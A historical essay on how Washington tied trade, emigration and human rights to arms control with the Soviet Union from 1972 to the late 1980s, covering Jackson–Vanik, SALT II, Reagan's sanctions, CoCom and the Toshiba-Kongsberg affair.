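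At the summit the two leaders also signed a declaration of Basic Principles, in which they promised to promote trade and not to seek advantage at each other's expense. Malik and Bush (1972) sent the declaration to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. The leaders did not conclude a trade agreement in Moscow, but they set up a joint commission to negotiate one.

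The grain deal came first, and Washington handled it badly as a reward. In July it offered $750 million in credit over three years for purchases of American grain. The Soviet harvest was failing, and buyers from Moscow quietly signed contracts with private American dealers for about 12 million tons of wheat, roughly seven times what the Soviets had bought after the 1963 test ban. Washington learned the size of the sale only afterwards, so it couldn't use it as leverage. The US government was still subsidizing wheat exports, so it helped to pay for the sale while American food prices rose. Kissinger later admitted that the Soviets had outmanoeuvred Washington.

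The agreements of 18 October 1972 were more deliberate. They had three main parts:

- **Tariffs.** Nixon promised to seek normal tariff rates for Soviet goods, which Congress had withdrawn in 1951.
- **Lend-lease.** Moscow agreed to pay at least $722 million by 2001 for American supplies left over from the Second World War. It would pay $48 million by July 1975 whatever happened, but the rest only if it received the normal tariffs.
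- **Credit.** Nixon made the Soviet Union eligible for loans from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances American exports.

Moscow had written its own linkage into the settlement, and its terms were more precise than Nixon's demands over Vietnam. Each side knew what it had to do and what it would get. But Nixon had promised lower tariffs that only Congress could restore, and Congress soon added a condition about emigration.

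Trade was also hard to withdraw as a reward, because once American farmers and manufacturers had Soviet customers, ending permission to sell would hurt them too. Hardt argues that Kissinger could not use trade selectively because businesses were eager to trade and Congress imposed its own restrictions, and that public hostility to military spending made it hard to threaten a new arms race.

### Was arms control a favour to Moscow?

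Nixon and Kissinger feared that, without linkage, Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" for its intransigence elsewhere. Nixon's letter cited the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which was followed by disarmament talks within nine months. He also recalled that when Dobrynin came to tell Johnson about the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Johnson received him quickly because he expected to set the date of a summit.

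These examples show that Moscow was willing to negotiate and use force around the same time. They are weaker evidence that withholding talks would have restrained it. The talks after Hungary failed, so Moscow gained little from them beyond publicity. When Johnson withheld the missile talks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet troops stayed.

Critics replied that arms control was no favour to Moscow, because Washington needed it just as much. Hardt argues that the Soviets treated SALT as a negotiation about a specific problem, not as part of a wider bargain about their conduct. Nixon (1969), in *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith*, said at the opening of the talks that limiting strategic arms was "in the mutual interest" of both countries. The United States had stopped adding intercontinental missiles at 1,054 while the Soviets were still building, so a freeze restrained Moscow's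 current programme more than Washington's. Kieninger cites the historian Francis Gavin's view that Nixon knew Americans did not want a bigger arms race after years of war in Vietnam. Nixon also wanted a deal before the 1972 presidential campaign, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*.

Moscow also gained from the agreements, especially from limits on missile defence, where it feared American technology, and from American recognition of it as an equal. But linkage requires the other side to want an agreement more, and there is little sign that Moscow wanted these more than Washington did. In SALT, Nixon had no leverage over the Soviet Union comparable to what Okinawa gave him over Japan.

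Linkage also made the arms agreements easier to attack. In 1973 Nixon's annual foreign policy report, which Kissinger wrote, presented SALT as part of a new relationship that made crises less likely. Americans could then judge the agreements by Soviet behaviour in the Middle East or Africa, even if Moscow kept to every missile limit. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he had feared SALT might have to bear "the whole weight of East-West relations", but Hardt blames him for much of that burden.

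## Jackson–Vanik and the fate of SALT II, 1973–1980

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who also thought Nixon had conceded too much in SALT, devised the condition that Congress added to Nixon's trade agreement. In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated Jews a "diploma tax" to emigrate, which The Forward reports could exceed ten years' salary. Jackson proposed withholding normal tariffs and government credit from Moscow until it let people leave, and Charles Vanik of Ohio sponsored the same measure in the House. Their amendment became section 402 of the Trade Act, which Gerald Ford signed on 3 January 1975.

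The Jackson–Vanik amendment tied trade to emigration and left arms control out. But Nixon and Kissinger had wanted to use trade to reward Soviet restraint in general, and they could not offer Moscow that reward once Congress had made it conditional on emigration.

### How section 402 works

The law applies to any country with a "nonmarket economy", in practice a communist one, that did not already have normal tariffs when the act took effect. It mentions neither Jews nor the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, a country that restricts emigration cannot have

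- normal tariff rates on its exports to the United States,
- credits, credit guarantees or investment guarantees from the US government, or
- a new commercial agreement with the United States.

A country fails the test if the president determines that it denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate. It also fails if it puts more than a nominal tax on emigration or exit papers, or charges citizens more than a nominal sum because they want to leave. Congress evidently wrote the rules on payments with the diploma tax in mind.

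The president can restore the benefits by reporting to Congress that the country no longer does any of these things, and must then update the report every six months. He can instead waive the test if he determines that a waiver would promote freer emigration and has "received assurances" about the country's future practices. The first waiver authority lasted 18 months. Since then, as OpenJurist's *19 USC 2432* sets out, the president has had to request a renewal every 12 months and give his reasons for each country, and Congress can refuse. Ford granted Romania a waiver in 1975, and President Jimmy Carter granted waivers to Hungary in 1978 and China in 1979.

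Moscow could let more Jews leave without explaining itself to anyone, but to get a waiver it had to give assurances about emigration, which the president would report to Congress. Giving them was difficult for Moscow because it would in effect be admitting that American legislators had a say in who left the Soviet Union.

### The cap on credit

On 4 January Ford signed a second law, which included an amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois. This law, the U.S. Congress' *Export-Import Bank Amendments of 1974* (1975), limited the bank's new loans and guarantees for exports to the Soviet Union to $300 million in total. No more than $40 million of this could go towards exploring for oil, gas and coal, and none could go towards producing them. The president could propose a higher limit, but both houses had to approve it.

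Moscow had hoped for as much as $40 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas, according to *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Freedman, 1982). In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1974), the Soviet ambassador recorded telling Kissinger that the cap came to $75 million a year for four years, "next to nothing" for two such large countries.

The cap would have applied even if Moscow had met the emigration condition, so Soviet leaders would have made the whole concession on emigration for a small fraction of the credit they wanted. The lower tariffs were probably worth less to them than the credit, since the Soviet Union sold the United States mostly raw materials, on which duties were already low. Freedman argues that Soviet leaders would have accepted Jackson's amendment in return for large credits, and that they gave up the trade agreement because of Stevenson's amendment.

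Stevenson also said that Congress would raise the funding cap only in return for Soviet concessions, which should cover arms control and the Middle East as well as emigration. Many senators had turned against subsidizing the Soviet economy after October 1973, when Moscow airlifted weapons to Egypt and Syria during the Yom Kippur War.

### A promise with three versions

Jackson's amendment won Soviet concessions before it became law. The Soviets first reduced the diploma tax for some emigrants. In March 1973, four days after the American treasury secretary visited Moscow, they let 44 Jews with higher education leave without paying. A journalist with official connections then explained in an Israeli newspaper that the tax would remain law but no longer be enforced.

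Jackson kept pressing, and in 1974 Kissinger negotiated with him and the Soviets in parallel. Kissinger told Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that Jackson wanted a more specific list of what Moscow must not do to people who applied to leave, such as requiring them to get their parents' consent.

On 18 October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters, which Jackson made public at the White House. Kissinger wrote that harassment of emigration applicants would end and that emigration would rise promptly from its 1973 level (Jewish Virtual Library, *Israel's Reaction to the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, 1974). Jackson's letter set a benchmark of 60,000 emigrants a year. In the text released by the White House (1974), Kissinger said only that Jackson's understandings would be "among the considerations" that guided the president. Three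 days later Ford's press secretary stated that Kissinger's letter contained all the assurances Moscow had given (Sonnenfeldt, *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*, 1974), which meant that Moscow had not promised the 60,000.

Gromyko gave yet another version in a letter he handed Kissinger in Moscow on 26 October. He wrote that the exchange had distorted the Soviet position and that his government had given no assurances. Kissinger did not tell Congress about the letter. The Soviet news agency TASS published it on 18 December, as the trade and credit bills were about to pass (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*).

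Kissinger was having breakfast with Dobrynin when an aide ran in with the news. Kissinger was furious until Dobrynin brought up the credit cap. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger then telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, shouted at him for not warning him about it, and hung up before Scowcroft had finished answering. Dobrynin did not quite believe that Kissinger hadn't known about the cap.

Ford considered a veto but signed both bills. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Kissinger told him on 11 January 1975 that Moscow had rejected the terms and considered itself free of its obligations under the 1972 agreement. Ford replied that this meant losing the lend-lease payment. Moscow had made most of that payment conditional on normal tariffs, so Congress's condition cost the US Treasury about $674 million.

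The timing partly supports Freedman's view that Moscow minded the credit cap more. Gromyko kept his complaint private for more than seven weeks and published it only when Congress was about to limit credit. But he had written it in October, and it was about the assurances. In January, Jackson sent an aide to suggest raising the cap to $1 billion over four years. Kissinger replied that this alone might not satisfy Moscow, and Dobrynin confirmed that it would not. The cap probably left Moscow with too little gain to justify the humiliation, which more credit would not have removed.

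### Did the law raise or lower emigration?

The figures for 1968 and 1969 are arrivals in Israel, from JTA's *Soviet Aliya Figures*. The other figures are total emigrants to Israel and the United States, from Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Trade and arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.2 | Johnson postpones the missile talks |
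| 1969 | 3.0 | SALT opens |
| 1970 | 1.0 | |
| 1971 | 13.1 | Breakthrough in SALT |
| 1972 | 31.7 | SALT I and the trade agreement |
| 1973 | 34.8 | Moscow stops collecting the diploma tax |
| 1974 | 20.6 | Kissinger–Jackson letters; Vladivostok |
| 1975 | 13.2 | Section 402 in force; Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 14.3 | |
| 1977 | 16.8 | |
| 1978 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 51.4 | SALT II signed |
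| 1980 | 21.5 | Grain embargo; SALT II shelved |

Critics of the law cite the fall in emigration between 1973 and 1975, but two thirds of that fall came in 1974, before Ford signed the act. Freedman notes that the Yom Kippur War may also have made Israel less attractive to emigrants. Supporters cite the record year of 1979, when the law had been in force for more than four years and Moscow again had hopes of a waiver. But the law's terms for the Soviet Union did not change between 1975 and 1980, while emigration almost quadrupled and then fell by more than half, which is a problem for both arguments. Something else must have been changing, even if the law influenced how Moscow responded to it.

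Demand alone does not explain the changes in emigration. JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* cites a study which found that about 598,000 Soviet Jews were sent invitations from Israel between 1968 and 1979, and about 229,000 received exit visas and reached Vienna. Not everyone with an invitation applied, but far more people had thought about leaving than Moscow let go. Freedman thinks Soviet leaders allowed more emigration when they wanted an arms agreement and American trade and feared that Washington would side with China. All three conditions were present in 1971–72 and again in 1979.

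*From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1975) suggests another reason for the low figures after 1974. It records a lunch on 15 January at which Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised that "no actions should be taken to increase emigration at this time". A rise would have helped Jackson argue that pressure worked. They wanted Moscow to hold emigration steady so that they could tell Congress the Soviets had not linked it to trade. Emigration then stayed at 13,000 to 14,000 a year for two years. The American government may therefore have discouraged an increase in emigration while legally committed to making it freer, although Dobrynin's record is the only evidence here for the advice, and Moscow had its own reasons to keep the figure low.

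Soviet Germans offer a rough comparison. West Germany had no equivalent of section 402 and was expanding its trade with Moscow. Emigration of Soviet Germans rose from 341 in 1970 to 6,517 in 1974, dipped to 5,827 in 1975 and reached 9,791 in 1976. It avoided most of the slump in Jewish emigration, which suggests that quiet bargaining with trade on offer produced steadier results. But this approach did not get more people out, since even in 1975 more than twice as many Jews as Germans left, from populations of roughly similar size.

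The best evidence that linkage worked is that Moscow suspended the diploma tax in 1973, while it could still hope to keep Jackson's amendment from becoming law. There is little evidence that the law raised emigration once it passed, and not much more that it caused the slump.

### From Vladivostok to Vienna

Ford and Brezhnev had met at Vladivostok in November 1974, between the Kissinger–Jackson letters and the publication of Gromyko's reply. They agreed that a new treaty, SALT II, would allow each side 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The treaty would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985. In the joint statement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, they said they expected to finish negotiating it in 1975.

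The trade quarrel did not stop this work. Brezhnev sent a message that the two governments should not be discouraged about trade and should pursue progress in everything else. Kissinger agreed with this compartmentalization in private, but he did not want to say so too clearly in public, and he hinted to senators that the issues were linked. At the January lunch he told Dobrynin that he would keep Congress guessing about how far the trade dispute might damage relations, because an anxious Congress would be more willing to change the law.

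SALT II still took four years longer than planned. The main obstacles were a new American cruise missile, the Soviet Backfire bomber, and the Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola. In March 1977 Carter proposed limits much lower than the Vladivostok figures, and Moscow angrily rejected them. The first agreement on offensive missiles expired that October, but both sides kept observing it while they negotiated. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty kept the 2,400 ceiling at first and was to lower it to 2,250 by the end of 1981.

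### Did lost trade remove a reason for restraint?

Kissinger thought the main damage would appear outside the arms talks. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from December 1974, he told Ford, "We have lost our leverage," and asked what the Soviets would now lose by abandoning détente. He had theorized that trade would give Soviet officials an interest in good relations, so that they would object if their government put those relations at risk, but he now said, "They won't do anything for $300 million."

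Events seemed to support his view. The Soviets and Cubans intervened in Angola in 1975–76 and in Ethiopia in 1977–78, and the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Moscow might have weighed these decisions differently if it had been expecting billions of dollars in loans.

But Moscow had been expecting those billions in October 1973, when it armed Egypt and Syria and urged other Arab states to join the war. Freedman notes that trade still rose sharply in 1975 and 1976, because Moscow could buy grain and machinery without normal tariffs or the Export-Import Bank. It had lost the prospect of much more trade. A very large loan would also have given Moscow some leverage, since American lenders would have wanted their money back whatever happened in Angola. Kissinger also had a reason to blame Congress, which had taken a large part of his policy out of his hands. His argument explains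 why Washington had fewer rewards to offer, but it is less convincing about what Moscow did in Africa.

### Carter and the TASS computer

Carter said he would not practise linkage. At a news conference in February 1977 he argued that his criticism of Soviet human rights abuses "can legitimately be severed" from work on nuclear weapons. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, replied on 13 March that the two could not be separated. Nine days later Brezhnev said that normal relations were unthinkable on such a basis, but in the same speech he said he was still interested in limiting strategic arms.

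The intervention in Ethiopia divided Carter's advisers. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to link it to SALT, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance did not. Carter sided with Vance to protect SALT, the negotiation he valued most, but showed his displeasure by suspending less important talks on limiting naval forces in the Indian Ocean.

In July 1978 a Soviet court tried Anatoly Sharansky, a Jewish dissident, for treason. Carter had publicly denied the charge that Sharansky worked for the Central Intelligence Agency. He now blocked the sale of an American computer to TASS, put exports of oil-drilling equipment under review, and cancelled his science adviser's trip to Moscow. But he let Vance's meeting with Gromyko on SALT go ahead in Geneva that week.

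Freedman sees the Geneva meeting as a weakness that undermined the protest, but it can equally be seen as compartmentalization working as intended. Carter punished Moscow by blocking the computer sale while continuing to negotiate over SALT, and the Soviets publicly repeated Vance's statement that SALT should not be linked to other questions. The Commerce Department allowed the sale in the spring of 1979, and Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty soon afterwards.

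This was a small test, because only a computer for a news agency was at stake. Unlike section 402, the measure was an export control that penalized particular conduct, and Carter could reverse it without asking Congress. He did not insist on Sharansky's release, so the sale went ahead while Sharansky was still in prison.

### January 1980

In August 1978 Carter told reporters that earlier embargoes on food exports had been very harmful to the United States, and that he did not intend to impose one. On 4 January 1980, less than two weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, he stopped the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union. He still allowed the 8 million tons a year that the United States had guaranteed in a 1975 agreement. The Soviet Union replaced much of the blocked grain with grain from Argentina and other suppliers.

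The day before the embargo, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on SALT II. He did not withdraw the treaty, and he said it was still in the national interest. But he had been short of the 67 votes he needed even before the invasion of Afghanistan ended the chance of ratification. In the autumn, a dispute about Soviet troops in Cuba had delayed the Senate's work. In December, ten of the seventeen members of the Armed Services Committee, including Jackson, backed a report against the treaty, and the other seven abstained.

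The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments said they would do nothing to undercut it as long as the other showed the same restraint. Compliance was imperfect. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 missiles and bombers when Brezhnev signed, and never made the cuts that a ratified treaty would have required. It did retire older missiles as it deployed new ones, and the United States dismantled old submarines to stay within the limits on multiple warheads. President Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but he continued the policy until May 1986, when even a ratified treaty would have expired. He cited Soviet violations of arms agreements in ending it, and that November the United States exceeded one of the limits.

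Linkage affected the treaty's negotiation and ratification very differently because different people had to agree at each stage. Carter and Brezhnev could sign despite Ethiopia and Sharansky because both wanted the treaty and neither needed anyone's permission to keep negotiating. Ratification also required senators' votes, and Carter could not stop them from judging the treaty by Soviet behaviour in general, even if he refused to do so himself. Nixon's assistant had warned the Soviets about this in 1969.

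The United States and the Soviet Union could observe SALT II without a Senate vote. As in the repeated game, the threat of losing the other side's restraint was enough to sustain most of the agreement, even after trade had collapsed, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. But this threat gave senators no reason to vote for the treaty, because they could oppose it in public while the president went on observing it.

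### Thirty-eight years of section 402

Kissinger assured Dobrynin in January 1975 that the White House would try to change the trade law that year. Dobrynin warned him that changing it would be impossible in 1976, a presidential election year. The plan failed. In 1977 Carter asked Congress to let the president grant normal tariffs each year if he judged emigration levels adequate, without requiring Soviet assurances, but that failed too.

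By the late 1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was letting more people leave. *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law* (Perkovich, 1988) argued for relaxing the Jackson–Vanik restrictions, but at a congressional hearing that May a legislator quoted a letter that described official policy as still supporting them (CSCE, *Soviet Trade Reform*, 1988). *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* (Freedman) puts Jewish emigration at 213,042 in 1990 and 179,720 in 1991, several times Jackson's benchmark. President George H. W. Bush waived the credit restrictions in December 1990, and Russia received normal tariffs in 1992. In 1994 President Bill Clinton found that Russia fully complied with the emigration test, but the law continued to apply to Russia for another eighteen years, with a new report due every six months.

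Repealing Jackson–Vanik would have required both houses of Congress to vote for what opponents could call a favour to Moscow. Since the president could keep tariffs normal without repeal, few businesses had a pressing reason to lobby for it. Legislators also had other complaints about Russia and could offer repeal in exchange for action on them. Presidents could drop their own penalties much more easily. The ban on the TASS computer lasted less than a year, and Reagan lifted the grain embargo after fifteen months.

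Businesses finally got a pressing reason to seek repeal in August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization. Russia could now deny American exporters the benefits of its membership as long as the United States kept normal tariffs conditional. In December Congress repealed section 402 for Russia. The same act imposed visa bans and asset freezes on Russians involved in the death in a Moscow jail of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud, and on others responsible for serious human rights abuses. Two weeks after President Barack Obama signed the act, Russia banned Americans from adopting Russian children.

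## Arms control during Reagan's sanctions and export controls, 1981–1989

Ronald Reagan took office promising the linkage that Carter had disowned. At his first news conference as president, on 29 January 1981, he said he could not negotiate over nuclear weapons without considering everything else that was going on, and added, "In other words, I believe in linkage." *Reagan and Russia* quotes his complaint that détente had been "a one-way street".

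Reagan broke his own rule within three months by lifting Carter's grain embargo on 24 April 1981, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and Moscow had offered nothing in return. On 30 November, American and Soviet negotiators opened talks in Geneva on *intermediate-range nuclear forces* (INF), missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. Reagan also kept to the limits of SALT II.

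In both cases Reagan needed the support of people who did not want linkage. He had promised American farmers that he would end the embargo. The NATO allies had agreed in 1979 to accept new American missiles only if Washington also tried to negotiate them away.

### Poland and the pipeline

Two weeks after the INF talks opened, the Polish government declared martial law and arrested thousands of members of Solidarity, an independent trade union. Reagan held Moscow largely responsible and announced sanctions on 29 December. According to Multinational Monitor (1982), the most significant was the suspension of export licences for computers, electronics, and oil and gas equipment, which threatened to cost American companies $100 million a year in high-technology contracts.

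Reagan exempted grain, and the INF talks resumed in January. But Secretary of State Alexander Haig refused to set a date for separate talks on long-range missiles while the repression in Poland continued.

The ban on oil and gas equipment affected a 5,700-kilometre pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. It stopped General Electric from sending rotors to the European firms building the compressors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). France and West Germany wanted the gas and the orders, and reaffirmed that they would supply the equipment.

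Washington then had to decide whether the ban covered equipment made in Europe. In February 1982 the State Department opposed including it, partly because it was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982). Reagan overruled the department on 18 June and extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. In the statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said his objective was reconciliation in Poland and that little had changed there since December.

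Eleven days later, the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) in Geneva. Poland was still under martial law, so in one month Reagan had increased the economic penalty and dropped the link between Poland and strategic arms talks. He was under pressure to negotiate because the allies wanted talks and hundreds of thousands of Americans had marched in New York on 12 June for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

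The allies defied the extended ban. Even the British government, led by Reagan's close friend Margaret Thatcher, ordered British firms to honour their contracts. Washington punished companies that did so by restricting their access to American oil and gas technology. In September a newspaper report in Papers Past described one likely target, John Brown Engineering, whose pipeline equipment was being loaded onto a Soviet freighter in Scotland as officials prepared the penalty.

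Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, after the allies had agreed to study tighter controls on strategic trade. The sanctions ended because they were harming the alliance, before Warsaw or Moscow had met the condition attached to them. Poland did not end martial law until July 1983, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline despite the sanctions.

Moscow did not leave the arms talks over the sanctions. In July 1982, a month after Reagan extended them, the chief INF negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods near Geneva and drafted a compromise. Both governments rejected it, Washington mainly because it gave up the Pershing II, a planned American missile.

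### The walkout of November 1983

The Soviet delegation left the INF talks on 23 November 1983 because of the 572 American missiles NATO planned to deploy in Western Europe. The plan was a response to the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that Moscow had been deploying since the mid-1970s. A draft speech in the Reagan Library's *President Address* (1984) gives the number of SS-20s as more than 360. Of the American missiles, Moscow particularly feared the Pershing II, because it might reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

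In 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this class, a proposal known as the *zero option*. Moscow refused to trade missiles it had already deployed for American missiles that were not yet in place. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the Soviets walked out of the talks the next day. In December they refused to set a date for resuming START.

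The Office of the Historian's *U.S.-Soviet Relations* calls that autumn the low point of the period. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Reagan denounced the attack but sent his negotiators back to Geneva within days. He also kept a five-year grain agreement that the two governments had signed a week before the attack. Over the next year, during the decade's worst break in arms control, the Soviet Union refused to discuss missiles but bought well over the 9 million tons of grain that the agreement required.

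Moscow's conditions for returning to the talks also concerned weapons. In October 1984 Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, reviewed the records of Foreign Minister Gromyko's recent meetings in Washington. He noted in a memo, held in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron October 1984 (2)* (1984), that Gromyko wanted the United States to change its positions on offensive nuclear arms and space weapons.

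Matlock was trying to interpret a private message that a Soviet official, Stanislav Menshikov, had sent through the president of the US-USSR Trade and Economic Council. This would have been a natural channel for a complaint about export controls, but Menshikov instead asked for some respect and "adjustments" in American policy. He didn't specify the adjustments, so they may have included trade, but Matlock found no sign of that in what Gromyko had said. Talks resumed in March 1985, covering strategic missiles, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space.

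### Shultz's case against rigid linkage

George Shultz, who replaced Haig in July 1982, had encouraged Reagan to meet Gromyko. He recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that he had reminded Reagan that Carter cancelled such meetings because Soviet troops had gone into Afghanistan. The troops were still there, but Reagan invited Gromyko anyway.

Three weeks after the visit, on 18 October 1984, Shultz set out his objections to linkage in a speech in Los Angeles. His argument runs roughly as follows:

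1. The United States should negotiate only for agreements that serve its own interests, so an agreement worth having is not a favour to Moscow.
2. Breaking off talks to punish Moscow therefore also costs the United States whatever it hoped to gain.
3. If Washington always reacts in this way, Moscow controls the timing, because any Soviet provocation can stop the talks.
4. The United States should still answer provocations, but with measures that counter the particular offence.
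5. It should therefore keep worthwhile talks and agreements going in all but exceptional circumstances.

Shultz compared Carter's response to the invasion of Afghanistan with Reagan's response when the Soviets shot down the airliner. Carter had stopped grain sales and shelved SALT II without getting the Soviet army out of Afghanistan, while Reagan had condemned the attack and kept negotiating. The comparison supports the claim that linkage can sacrifice other interests without achieving its aim. It is weaker evidence that Shultz's alternative worked, since the Soviets left the talks less than three months after the attack.

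A better example appears in his memoirs, *Turmoil and Triumph* (1993). In February 1983 Reagan privately asked Ambassador Dobrynin to help two families of Pentecostal Christians who had taken refuge in the American embassy in Moscow five years earlier. Reagan promised not to boast if they got out. Both families left that summer. Reagan had not demanded the kind of public assurances Jackson wanted, so Moscow could let the families go without seeming to obey Congress.

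Supporters of linkage disputed Shultz's first premise. They argued that whether an agreement serves American interests depends partly on whether Moscow will keep it, and that Moscow's conduct elsewhere is evidence of whether it will. This is reasonable for agreements that rest on trust, but it applies less to those that satellites or inspectors can check.

They also doubted that an administration eager for agreements would punish misconduct as firmly as Shultz's fourth step requires. *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the case of Miroslav Medvid, a Ukrainian sailor who twice jumped from a Soviet ship near New Orleans in October 1985. American officials handed him back, which Heritage attributes to the summit due in Geneva the next month. The officials maintained that Medvid had told them he wanted to go home. If Heritage was right, the administration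 was letting arms control influence its response on human rights while denying that the two were linked.

Shultz kept to his position before the next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Foreign Policy Under Attack, Heads for Iceland*, he warned that relations could not improve for long while Soviet citizens lacked basic rights, but said Washington should "go ahead" with arms reductions that served its interests. He was separating particular agreements from the wider relationship, which he still tied to Soviet conduct.

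### A stricter CoCom

The administration was tightening the strategic embargo throughout these negotiations. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the CoCom governments had agreed to allow no more exceptions for embargoed goods going to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, and further high-level meetings followed in 1983 and 1985. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* lists the main results:

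- They added certain machine tools, dry docks, robots, software and equipment for making semiconductors to the control list.
- They settled a ten-year argument about computers by freeing the less powerful ones.
- They created a group of military advisers and improved the Paris headquarters.

In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel (1989) relays a complaint by Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, that CoCom's headquarters had about a dozen permanent staff and had once copied its reports on a hand-cranked machine.

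The National Academies' panel thought the stricter system was fairly effective, but warned Washington against mixing strategic controls with sanctions for political conduct. The allies agreed that they should keep military technology from Moscow, but not that they should give up a gas pipeline because of Poland. The pipeline dispute made it harder for them to cooperate on controlling military technology.

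The no-exceptions policy combined the two purposes. The goods were on the list for military reasons, but the refusal to consider exceptions was a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President George H. W. Bush dropped the policy in May 1989, three months after the last Soviet troops left, but the underlying embargo remained.

### The propeller machines

The most notorious breach of the embargo began in 1980. An American naval spy, John Walker, had helped Moscow discover that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organization, looked for machines that could cut smoother propeller blades and approached the Japanese company Toshiba Machine through a small trading firm.

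In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could control its cutting tool along nine axes at once, so it could shape large, complicated blades accurately. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided them. CoCom banned the export of such machines to the Soviet bloc if they had three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two and would go to an electric utility in Leningrad, when in fact they went to a shipyard. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes a further sale of four five-axis machines in 1983, for $10.7 million.

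Accounts differ on how the West found out. In one, the trading firm's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. In the other, the Pentagon noticed quieter submarines and traced the cause. The affair became public in the spring of 1987, which helped officials who wanted strict controls. An influential National Academy of Sciences report had just strengthened the case for reform, but according to Multinational Monitor (1987), the reformers lost momentum because of the scandal.

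One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. The size of the damage is uncertain, since other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

It is also unclear how much the machines quietened Soviet submarines. Toshiba's lawyers reported that its engineers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. American officials replied that the submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. But the Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already quieter than earlier Soviet submarines, and a press report in the CIA's files credits several techniques, including better-machined engines and sound-absorbing hull coatings. The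 machines probably helped, but they cannot account for improvements made before the Soviets had them.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the two top executives of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary but could charge only one person before a two-year time limit expired. In Washington, a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and the Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products for two to five years.

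The administration opposed this, arguing in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) that punishing allied companies by law would make their governments less willing to cooperate and might provoke retaliation. Congress passed a milder version in August 1988. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix*, the law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, and barred them and their parent companies from most US government contracts. By then Norway had shut the trading subsidiary down.

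### Why the INF Treaty escaped the scandal

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, about eight months after the scandal broke. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 846 on the American side and 1,846 on the Soviet side. Each country could send inspectors to the other's bases and station a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. To prevent some likely obstructions, the treaty required each country to issue visas to agreed lists of inspectors and gave the inspectors diplomatic protection.

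The scandal did not affect the treaty, probably mainly because Washington blamed its allies for it. Moscow had never promised to respect CoCom's rules, so it had broken no agreement with the United States. The remedies the administration listed that September were stricter laws in Japan and Norway, better enforcement by CoCom, and joint US-Japanese research on tracking submarines. None required anything from the Soviet Union. Congress was also angry with Japan over its large trade surplus, which made Toshiba a convenient target.

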